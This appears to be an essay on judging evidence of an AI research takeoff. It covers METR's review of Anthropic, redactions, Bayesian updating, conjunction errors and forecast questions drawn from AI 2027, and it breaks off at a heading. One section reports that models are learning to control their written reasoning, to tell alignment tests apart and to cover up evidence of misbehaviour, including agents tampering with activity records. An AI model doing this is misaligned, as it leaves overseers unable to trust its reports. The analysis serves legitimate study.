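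Joel Becker and colleagues at METR tested this in 2025, in a trial whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, but it had added 19 percent. The trial shows that a sincere answer can be wrong even about whether AI helps. It doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are slower with AI, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than the company's internal models.

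In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and its coarse answer options.

The rise between the two Slack polls may be more informative than either result. If employees exaggerate by the same factor each time, their answers double only when the real gain doubles. That reasoning fails if different people answered each poll, or if everyone expected more from a newer model.

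### What the unreleased models add

Outsiders had some hints before November. In spring 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 had followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, and that Mythos had arrived two months later. He thought an acceleration might be starting but that it was too early to tell. Release dates are hard to interpret because companies choose them and may rush a model out to beat a rival.

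Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, Thomas Kwa argued from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must be making individual researchers more than twice as productive (METR's *Notes* summarise his article). Forecasters without inside access have to infer unpublished quantities from published ones in this way.

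Anthropic's unreleased models made the case much stronger. The company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. 新智元 gives Model 4 an index score of 178.6, compared with 174.5 and 172.5 for the public models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

The internal models' scores kept pulling away from the old trend, so Mowshowitz thinks nobody can still argue that Mythos was a single jump after which progress returned to its old pace. A sceptic who looked only at the public models could still have argued this. Including the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That difference is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the internal models matter more as evidence that the faster progress continued than for their effect on the estimate.

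A writer would record that staff knew of Model 2 in July and that the public learned of it on 5 November, at least three months later. By then Anthropic had trained two more models.

### What Anthropic took out

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

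The company's analysis of bottlenecks, for example, is missing. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress from accelerating in the next 12 months. It also admitted that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't tell what changed METR's mind, or whether another month of access would have changed it again.

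In a statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that the details are commercially sensitive, and that explaining exactly what is driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

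METR said the public can't judge the redacted evidence, reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere or draw its own conclusions. It said people therefore have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

McCandlish's worry about a road map is plausible, since a rival could copy whatever had worked. But a company that cared only about its commercial position would give the same reason, so the statement doesn't help outsiders tell the two motives apart. METR's independence helps more. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, although they give it access to their models.

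A public report can also leave out information without redacting anything. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

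A reader in August who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could not tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. A writer's record should therefore include the words that each group received. A minister who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" and an evaluator who reads "plausibly more than 2" could argue believably while both quoting the same company accurately.

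### Traces that stop working

Some traces stop being useful during the takeoff they are supposed to reveal. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models already score so close to the maximum that a better model can't score noticeably higher. An observer who relied on these tests would see scores level off while the models kept improving.

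Anthropic has since introduced a measure with more room to rise. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from almost nothing in February to about a quarter in August. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would be too high if those models gave Claude too much credit. The share also doesn't measure how fast the research is going, since an AI could lead half of a company's projects while all of them were waiting for chips.

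The written reasoning of AI models may also be becoming less useful as evidence. Many models reason in words before they act, and overseers read those words for signs of deception. In an experiment that METR summarises, researchers gave four models a small amount of training in following instructions about how to write their reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the models' average score for controlling what they wrote rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. Both figures are low, but a model that can control its written reasoning could also leave things out of it. METR's researchers also found in November that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from ability tests. Good behaviour on an alignment test is weaker evidence if the model knows what the test is for.

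AI systems may also tamper with the records. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A writer can add a column to the record showing whether the AI could alter each trace. It could probably alter a log on the developer's own computers, but it would have more difficulty altering the security logs of a firm it had broken into, and more still altering the memory of the engineer who saw the chart.

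Other evidence doesn't pass through an AI developer. METR researchers have looked for signs that AI has sped up the rate of published discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. They have also studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, separating the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. No company can redact such evidence, but it lags behind what companies do with their best unreleased models.

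### How far one sign should move a belief

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a takeoff has begun. An evaluator with inside access then reports that a company's pace of progress has doubled. The forecaster thinks the chance of such a report is 80 percent if a takeoff has begun and 40 percent if it hasn't, since AI could double the pace of research and then not increase it further.

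Imagine 100 worlds that fit everything the forecaster knew beforehand. A takeoff has begun in 20 of them, and the report appears in 16 of those. In the other 80 there is no takeoff, and the report appears in 32. So it appears in 48 worlds altogether, and a takeoff has begun in 16 of the 48, or 33 percent. Written as a formula, this is

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48 = 0.33

The forecaster should take the takeoff more seriously but still consider it half as likely as the alternative.

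The same calculation works for any sign. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each row starts from 20 percent.

| Sign | Chance if a takeoff has begun | Chance if not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a model better than its last | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20% |
| Staff say AI has made them ten times as productive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| An evaluator with access reports a doubled pace | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% |
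| A senior researcher resigns and says a takeoff has begun | 0.1 | 0.05 | 33% |
| An evaluator with access reports a tenfold pace | 0.3 | 0.01 | 88% |

The better model is worthless as a sign of takeoff because it is equally likely in both futures. It appears in 19 of the 20 takeoff worlds and 76 of the other 80, so takeoff worlds are still 20 percent of the 95 in which it appears. Writers like such signs because they make a story feel as if it is coming true. The resignation is unlikely in either future, but it changes the belief as much as the doubled pace does, because only the ratio between an event's probabilities in the two futures matters, and that ratio is the same for both events.

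A takeoff story can help a forecaster estimate only how likely each sign would be if a takeoff were happening. To estimate how likely each sign would be otherwise, somebody has to imagine the same months without a takeoff and ask how many of the same things would happen anyway. Even a page of notes on such a story would reveal most of the signs that are worthless as evidence because they are about as likely without a takeoff.

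Forecasters also have to avoid counting one sign several times. KSL, NDTV and ETV Bharat all carried largely the same news story about METR's findings. If a forecaster treated five such articles as independent signs, each twice as likely under a takeoff, the 20 percent probability would rise to 89 percent. All five depend on one investigation, so the forecaster should update only once. Several forecasters moved their dates after reading METR's report, and those new dates shouldn't count as separate evidence either, because the report led to them.

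### What silence means

If the evaluator's report makes a takeoff more likely in the forecaster's view, its absence has to make one less likely, so it is a mistake to treat both as evidence of a takeoff. Of the 100 worlds, 4 with a takeoff and 48 without one produce no report, so when no report appears, the chance of a takeoff falls to 4 out of 52, or about 8 percent. The forecaster has a 48 percent chance of ending up at 33 percent and a 52 percent chance of ending up at 8 percent, which averages to the original 20 percent.

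But the fall to 8 percent assumes the evaluator can get in and publish. If the company lets nobody in, no report can appear in any of the 100 worlds, so its absence leaves the belief at 20 percent. If the evaluator has an even chance of getting in and being free to publish, whether or not a takeoff has begun, the absence of a report lowers the belief only to 16 percent. A forecaster who expects more secrecy should therefore be less reassured by silence, though silence still isn't evidence for a takeoff.

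Silence can be evidence of a takeoff when it is new. Suppose a company has published its index scores every quarter and suddenly stops. If it would stop with probability 0.6 during a takeoff and 0.3 otherwise, the belief rises from 20 to 33 percent, as it did with the evaluator's report. But the company might have other reasons to stop. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and a company in that position may say less on its lawyers' advice. If that raised the probability of stopping without a takeoff from 0.3 to 0.55, the belief would rise only to 21 percent.

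METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, but not what had been redacted. Without that right, the public couldn't have told a report with little evidence from one whose best evidence Anthropic had removed. In a story with the same arrangement, an evaluator could tell a parliamentary committee in September that the most important page is blank at the company's request, and the members would have to decide what to do without knowing what was on it.

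## Judging how probable a detailed story is

A forecaster needs a starting probability to update on signs, such as the 20 percent in the earlier examples. People without a survey or growth model to consult often base theirs on a story, and a good story tends to make their estimate too high. Each added detail can make a story more convincing, but it is also one more thing that could turn out to be false.

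### Multiplying the steps

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best AI in February and an employee leaks a memo in October. Every future that contains both events also contains the theft, while some futures contain the theft and no leak. The two events together therefore can't be more probable than the theft alone. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

To find the probability of a longer chain, a reader multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

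0.8^10 = 0.107

or about 11 percent. A reader who finds every page of such a story likely should still bet heavily against it.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Each probability should be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that staff find evidence against their AI, and a 50 percent chance that somebody leaks it if they do. The chance that both happen is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. This is also the overall chance of a leak, because without the evidence there is nothing to leak. Multiplying 20 percent by that overall chance would give 2 percent, a fifth of the correct figure.

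### Linda and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the conjunction rule. They told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second answer, which breaks the rule.

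The two psychologists think the students judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, so another group saw that option reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In that group, 57 percent still rated the feminist teller as likelier. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the mistake.

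Another of their experiments is closer to a takeoff scenario. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that nobody saw both versions, so the first group can't have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

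The experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of Poland, and the second group's higher estimate was more sensible. In that case the second group learned something from the detail, but it also applies to the suspension alone, which must be at least as likely as the suspension plus an invasion. Likewise, a reader persuaded by a scenario should raise their estimate for its outcome to at least their estimate for the whole scenario.

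Adding a motive can also make an action seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several things he might have done. When one item was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the item added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50 percent did, although he could have killed the employee for many other reasons. A motive raised the estimates most when it was believable but not obvious. Novelists try to supply motives like that for their characters' actions, so it helps to ask how likely an action would seem without its explanation.

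The two psychologists also warned that scenarios are biased towards plans that succeed. Each step towards success may look likely, but a plan can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. If an AI has a ten-step plan for taking power and each step has a 95 percent chance of working, the plan still fails about four times in ten. A story about the failure would have to show one of those unlikely ways, and readers would probably find it contrived.

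### Imagining too many futures

Picturing an event can change how likely it seems. Psychologists have found that people who imagine catching a disease think they are more likely to catch it if its symptoms are easy to picture, and less likely if the symptoms are hard to picture. Readers of takeoff stories may therefore overrate the chance of a war or an engineered virus and underrate the chance of a gradual loss of control that is hard to picture.

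The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political and economic experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise from around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts first gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up, and these added up to 1, as they should. They then considered many specific scenarios that combined election results, the referendum, economic downturns and different degrees of bitterness. The probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average, although only one could happen.

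Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who apply one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who combine many smaller ideas. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but they did worse in this exercise, with totals averaging 2.09. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *Mind Wide Open* that foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most vulnerable. Hedgehogs protected themselves by scoffing at the strange scenarios.

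Scaling such estimates down until they add up to 1 doesn't fully correct them. Suppose an expert starts with a 20 percent chance that Canada breaks up and an 80 percent chance that it doesn't. She then imagines a dozen ways it could break up, and their probabilities total 78 percent, while her figure for a united Canada is still 80. Scaling the total of 158 down to 100 puts the chance of a break-up at 49 percent, more than twice her original estimate, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. Something like this happened to Tetlock's foxes. Collins reports that their estimates didn't return to their first answers after the adjustment, and that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

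Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, but Caplan thinks Tetlock's results make the consultants look overconfident themselves. Two exercises, on Canada and Japan, can't settle whether scenarios are useful, but they show that reading more scenarios doesn't reliably improve probability estimates. A reader who finds each of the Centre for Future Generations' five futures about 30 percent likely has given them a total probability of 150 percent, which is impossible if only one of them can happen.

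### Evidence from fiction

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky warned against generalising from fictional evidence. He objected to people who respond to a possible danger from AI by citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were observed cases. A screenwriter chose those events, probably because they made a good film. Even fifty films about robot uprisings and none about an uneventful takeoff would not be evidence of what machines will do, because the count would reflect what audiences will pay to see.

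A story's influence is hard to escape. Someone who insists that real AI will be nothing like the Terminator is still comparing it to the Terminator, and may never consider a danger that doesn't involve robots.

Careful scenarios can mislead people in the same way. Someone who cites Agent-4's deception in *AI 2027* as a reason to expect deceptive AI is using an invented event as evidence. OpenAI's agents did try to tamper with records of their own activity in July 2026, so that attempt can count as evidence, though of something much less dramatic. A writer can also cite the argument that led Kokotajlo and colleagues to make Agent-4 deceptive, since a reader can assess that argument without the story.

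### When multiplication gives too low an answer

Sceptics can misuse the conjunction rule too. In *The AI 2027 Scenario: How realistic is it?*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, supposed that the scenario needs eight critical conditions. He gave each a 5 percent chance, which he considered very generous, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. The chance that all eight are met is then 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 26 billion, and Marcus concluded that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

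The result depends almost entirely on the 5 percent. With 50 percent for each condition, the result is 0.4 percent, and with 80 percent it is 17 percent. One development that Marcus called a longshot was AI that greatly helps with AI research by the end of 2025. In November 2026 METR attributed most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, which suggests that 5 percent was too low for that condition, even if the date was too early.

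Calculations like this can commit what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the error as splitting an event into many stages and slightly underestimating the probability of each. Each estimate looks reasonable because people are comfortable with middling probabilities, but the product is far too small. If ten stages each have a 90 percent chance and a cautious analyst puts each at 80 percent, the product falls from 35 percent to 11 percent. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, claims that people who estimate the chance of an AI takeover in stages get systematically low answers.

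Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is valid, but people often put in the wrong numbers because they forget that the early steps would change their minds about the later ones. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, with an even chance of each, and a scenario needs five milestones. Each milestone has a 90 percent chance if progress is fast and a 10 percent chance if it is slow, so its chance considered alone is 50 percent. Multiplying five of these gives 3 percent. The correct answer is about 30 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that progress is fast, and in that case the chance of reaching all five is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Reaching the first milestone is strong evidence that progress is fast, and it raises the chance of the second from 50 to 82 percent.

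People also multiply by the probabilities of steps that the outcome doesn't need. Marcus was calculating the chance that the whole scenario unfolds as written, so he had to include every step. But AI could escape human control without Chinese spies, a leaked memo or a committee vote, so the probability of the full story is a poor estimate of the probability of its ending.

### Pricing the outcome apart from the path

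A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by estimating the outcome separately from the story's route to it. Suppose a takeoff in a novel begins in March, and the public finds out in October when an employee sends a memo to a newspaper. The forecaster wants to know how likely the public is to find out within a year if a takeoff begins. With invented numbers, the estimate might look like this.

| How the public first finds out | Probability |
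|---|---|
| An employee sends a memo to a newspaper in October, as in the novel | 2% |
| Some other leak | 18% |
| Outsiders trace an accident to the company's AI | 15% |
| The company announces it | 20% |
| A government or an outside evaluator reveals it | 10% |
| Something else | 5% |
| The public doesn't find out within a year | 30% |

If a takeoff begins, the public has a 70 percent chance of finding out within a year, but the novel's path to that outcome, in which an employee sends a memo in October, has only a 2 percent chance. Proving that no employee could send that memo in October would therefore lower the chance of the outcome by at most two percentage points. A stronger criticism would target something that every path requires, such as the takeoff itself. If a takeoff has only a 30 percent chance of beginning, the chance that one begins and the public finds out within a year is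 21 percent.

Each row describes how the public *first* finds out, so no future appears in two rows and the forecaster can add up the probabilities. Otherwise a year with both a leak and an accident would count twice. Listing many routes can make a forecaster overestimate a probability as badly as listing many stages can make them underestimate it. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10 percent chance gets a 65 percent chance that at least one happens. If each really has a 3 percent chance, the combined chance is 26 percent.

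Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages also reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 percent of students gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, the error rate fell to 25 percent, and when they also asked how many were over 55, it fell to 11 percent. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who had a long dispute with the pair (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*), argues that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. In this experiment the bias shrank a great deal but didn't disappear.

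A reader can apply this to a takeoff story by imagining 100 futures, counting those that contain the outcome, and then counting how many of those also contain the theft, the leak and the vote. The reader should write down the first count before reading the story, and afterwards change it only for a reason they can name, such as a route they had overlooked. Tetlock's experts show how far an estimate can drift without such a reason.

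### The story that is too calm

A writer who knows that each added detail makes a story less probable may include only likely events, and will then produce the uneventful future that Lifland described to AXRP. But if an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month, the chance of at least one in 24 months is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52 percent.

The calm story is nevertheless the most probable single sequence. A story whose only extraordinary event comes in month 14 has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97^23, or 1.5 percent. The 24 stories of this kind, one for each month, have a combined probability of 36 percent. Futures with two or more such events have a probability of 16 percent. The writer therefore has to choose between a story that is probably too calm and one that is almost certainly wrong about when the event happens.

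Lifland said the answer depends on how abstractly one describes the future. In this example, "something extraordinary happens within two years" is a good forecast, while "a coup takes place in month 14" is a bad one. But a scenario writer can't describe life after something extraordinary without specifying what happened. Hardly anyone writing in early 2025 would have included an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A writer who had would have looked reckless, even though a serious incident of some kind by then was far more likely than that particular one.

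Lifland thought perhaps the team should have "sampled more crazy things happening". A writer could do this literally by drawing a random number from 1 to 100 for each month of the story and adding an extraordinary event whenever the number is 3 or lower. If the writer tells readers about the draw, they will know not to treat the event's timing as a prediction. The draw decides only when an event happens, so the writer still has to think of what it is.

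### The year in the title

The title of *AI 2027* has misled readers because a forecast's most likely year (its mode) can be very different from its middle year (its median). When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, 2027 was their mode, but their medians were later. The table uses an invented forecast to show how the two can differ.

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
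|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7% | 7% |
| 2027 | 15% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 34% |
| 2029 | 9% | 43% |
| 2030 | 7% | 50% |
| After 2030, or never | 50% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2030. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because a breakthrough can't arrive in the past but can be late by any number of years. The forecaster could call 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI and still think there's a 78 percent chance that the year will pass without it.

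A year in a title can't convey any of this. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo now expected AI to take longer to become able to code autonomously. His forecast had changed, but the headline makes it sound as if he had moved a scheduled date. One of the scenario's writers argued for a while for the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which would have avoided the problem, though fewer people might have talked about it.

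The scenario is set in the single most likely year, but its plot requires much more than the right year. In the invented forecast, 2027 has a 15 percent chance. If the year were right and events then had a 10 percent chance of broadly following the story, the chance of both would be 1.5 percent.

### Asking for the missing probabilities

Marcus's main objection in *The AI 2027 Scenario* is that a serious forecast would have given probabilities for the important steps, such as making AI agents reliable or a particular political choice, and for other ways the future might go. This objection does not depend on his multiplication. Because AI 2027 doesn't give those probabilities, he calls it fiction. The story reminded him of the Linda problem, and he says its narrative techniques persuade readers more than its forecasting does.

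He makes an exception for the supplement on when AI will code better than any human, which he considers thoughtful. But he points out that all the forecasters in it allow for much later dates, some beyond 2050, and that only one gives even a 50 percent chance by 2027. In his view, the main text conveys none of this doubt.

Lifland addressed the problem in his interview with AXRP, though he didn't reply to Marcus directly. He said that a vague account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to discuss, even if each is unlikely. The team tried to choose what it thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. Lifland also mentioned the numerical forecasts in the panel beside the story.

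Tversky and Kahneman offer some support for this defence. They note that a forecast of 6 to 9 percent inflation can be more valuable than one of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. A useful forecast has to give up some probability to be informative. But Marcus is right that readers can judge whether the added detail is worthwhile only if the forecaster says how much less likely it makes the forecast. The team could have put rough odds for the theft, the leak and the committee's vote in the footnotes without slowing the story down. It had at least some of the numbers, such as Lifland's 10 or 20 percent for the AI's goals.

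## Turning the story into forecasts and scoring them

Even if a scenario includes no odds, readers can break it into questions that later events will answer, write down their own probabilities, and check in a year or two how well they did.

### From sentences to questions

The late 2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is good practice because it contains very different kinds of claims. A reader starts by copying out every sentence that could turn out false, then discards those that wouldn't change what they expect to happen next. For example, business gurus in the chapter tell job seekers that familiarity with AI is the most important skill on a résumé, but the takeoff would go ahead whatever the gurus said. Some of the discarded claims are easy to check, such as the chapter's mention of an anti-AI protest by 10,000 people in Washington. Newspapers would report the turnout,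 but a forecaster who predicted it correctly would learn little about the speed of AI research.

Each remaining claim needs a date, a source and a rule for deciding whether it came true. A claim with all three is resolvable, so two people who disagree about it beforehand should agree on the outcome once the date has passed.

| Claim in the story | Possible question |
|---|---|
| The stock market goes up 30 percent in 2026 | Will the S&P 500 close 2026 at least 30 percent above its 2025 close, according to the index's publisher? |
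| The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Will unemployment among recent computer science graduates rise by at least two percentage points in 2026, according to a named official survey? |
| Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027 | Before July 2027, will the US government publicly accuse China of stealing a leading developer's best model? |

The last question is a substitute for asking about the theft directly, since outsiders can't observe a secret theft. Forecasters have to allow for the chance that the answer is no even if the theft took place. The first question would be more informative with several thresholds, because someone who gives 60 percent to a rise of at least 10 percent and 5 percent to a rise of at least 30 percent has shown how likely they think rises of different sizes are.

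Loose wording can make a seemingly clear question hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed to have failed after AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, but the case was more ambiguous on a closer look. "Able to" is risky wording in a forecast because an AI might write a publishable paper that nobody submits, or a journal might take more than a year to accept it. The question "Will one of these five journals accept such a paper by 31 December?" has a definite answer, though that answer depends partly on how fast the journals work.

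### A speed-up of 1.5 in early 2026

The claim that AI makes AI research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 matters much more than the claim about the stock market, and is much harder to turn into a question. OpenBrain is fictional, so the question needs a real company. Anthropic is the obvious choice because outsiders have examined it. A first draft might read: "In the first quarter of 2026, did Anthropic make algorithmic progress at least 1.5 times as fast as it would have without AI, according to METR's best published estimate?"

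Nobody can observe the same company in the same quarter without AI, so the answer will always be an estimate. The public evidence for early 2026 was also poor. Anthropic's February risk report relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed little. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, neither of which an outside forecaster could get.

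METR's much deeper investigation in the autumn doesn't settle the question either. Its published figures compare Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its earlier pace, but resolving the question requires a figure for January to March. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. The required figure might therefore exist but be unavailable for outsiders to cite.

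The closest public figure is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), where one version of the forecast assumes that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. That figure covers all AI progress, while the scenario's 1.5 covers only algorithms. By the averaging rule, 1.2 overall means about 1.4 for algorithms, so the scenario would have been slightly too fast. But such estimates are uncertain by far more than the gap between 1.4 and 1.5, so the question could resolve either way by luck.

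AI Futures Project judged that this speed-up was behind the scenario's pace, largely because the team had set its estimate for early 2025 too high. When it published *AI 2027*, METR had not yet released its trial in which programmers were slower with AI. By the team's revised estimate, AI helped about as much in late 2025 as the team had originally thought it did at the start of the year.

The question also needs a rule for missing evidence. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the true speed-up passes the threshold and, independently, a 50 percent chance that the company lets anyone publish the evidence. If missing evidence counts as a no, the chance of a yes is 30 percent, which readers could mistake for doubt about the speed-up. It is better to ask separately whether an estimate will appear and what it will be, and to cancel the second question if none appears. Even that doesn't fully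 solve the problem if the company looks at the number before deciding whether to release it.

A question writer could name a second source in case METR's estimate is unusable. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks. That analysis could serve as the second source, although Anthropic would then be assessing its own progress.

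### Restating Anthropic's prediction

Predictions by real companies often need the same treatment. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025 the AI safety group Redwood Research restated this prediction so that it could fail, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

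Redwood Research inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI should be able to do almost all AI research without people, at least as fast as people could. It should also be able to do almost all the remote scientific work at a given company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction is clearly false if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027. The result is less clear if AI can do only some of them, though Redwood treats automated AI research as the minimum. Redwood concedes that outsiders may have to wait longer for an answer if the company hasn't released its best model.

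Anthropic didn't give a clear probability. It wrote "we expect" in some statements and only "could" in others, so Redwood assumed it meant about 50 percent. Redwood's own estimate was 6 percent.

If Anthropic was right, people needed to know before July 2027. Redwood therefore worked out what someone who believed the prediction should expect along the way. It compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60 percent of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

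| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given | Virtually all AI research |

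Even with a milestone this specific, it can be unclear after its date whether it was met. In polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in October 2026, far above the fivefold speed-up in the September row. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff also told METR that research was advancing mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, which is hard to reconcile with AI completing months-long tasks by itself.

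Redwood decided against using the share of code that AI writes as its measure, though it would have been easier to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by sometime between June and September 2025. Redwood thought this hadn't come true, and that it wouldn't have meant much even if it had. At the time, AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, but employees said it made them only 20 to 40 percent faster.

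### Questions at the forks

Where a story branches, a forecaster needs conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. For the October 2027 fork in *AI 2027*, one could ask, "If employees of a leading developer publicly report before 2028 that its best AI is deceiving them, will the company stop using that AI within 30 days?" Another question could be whether a rival will release a better model within three months if the company stops. If a question's condition isn't met, the question is void and nobody gets a score for it.

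Conditional forecasts don't by themselves show what a decision would cause. Forecasters might think disaster more likely if a government orders a pause than if it doesn't, simply because governments would order pauses when the danger was already obvious. Someone choosing a policy has to ask how the same situation would turn out with and without the pause.

A long scenario could generate hundreds of conditional questions, most of which would be useless. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees as a formal way to choose among them. Interviewers ask experts which events over the next few years would most change their minds about a distant outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI. These events become the branches of a tree. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the distant outcome would be with and without it.

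Suppose a forecaster puts some distant disaster at 20 percent and can ask only one of two questions. The event in question A has an even chance of happening, and the forecaster would move to 22 percent if it did and 18 percent if it didn't. The event in question B has only a 10 percent chance, but would raise the estimate to 65 percent, while its absence would lower it to 15. On average, question A moves the forecaster by 2 percentage points. Question B moves the forecaster by

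0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 5 = 9

percentage points, so it is much more informative, although the event probably won't happen. For a takeoff story, question A might be about next year's test scores, and question B about an AI that secretly alters its successor.

### How the scenarios have done

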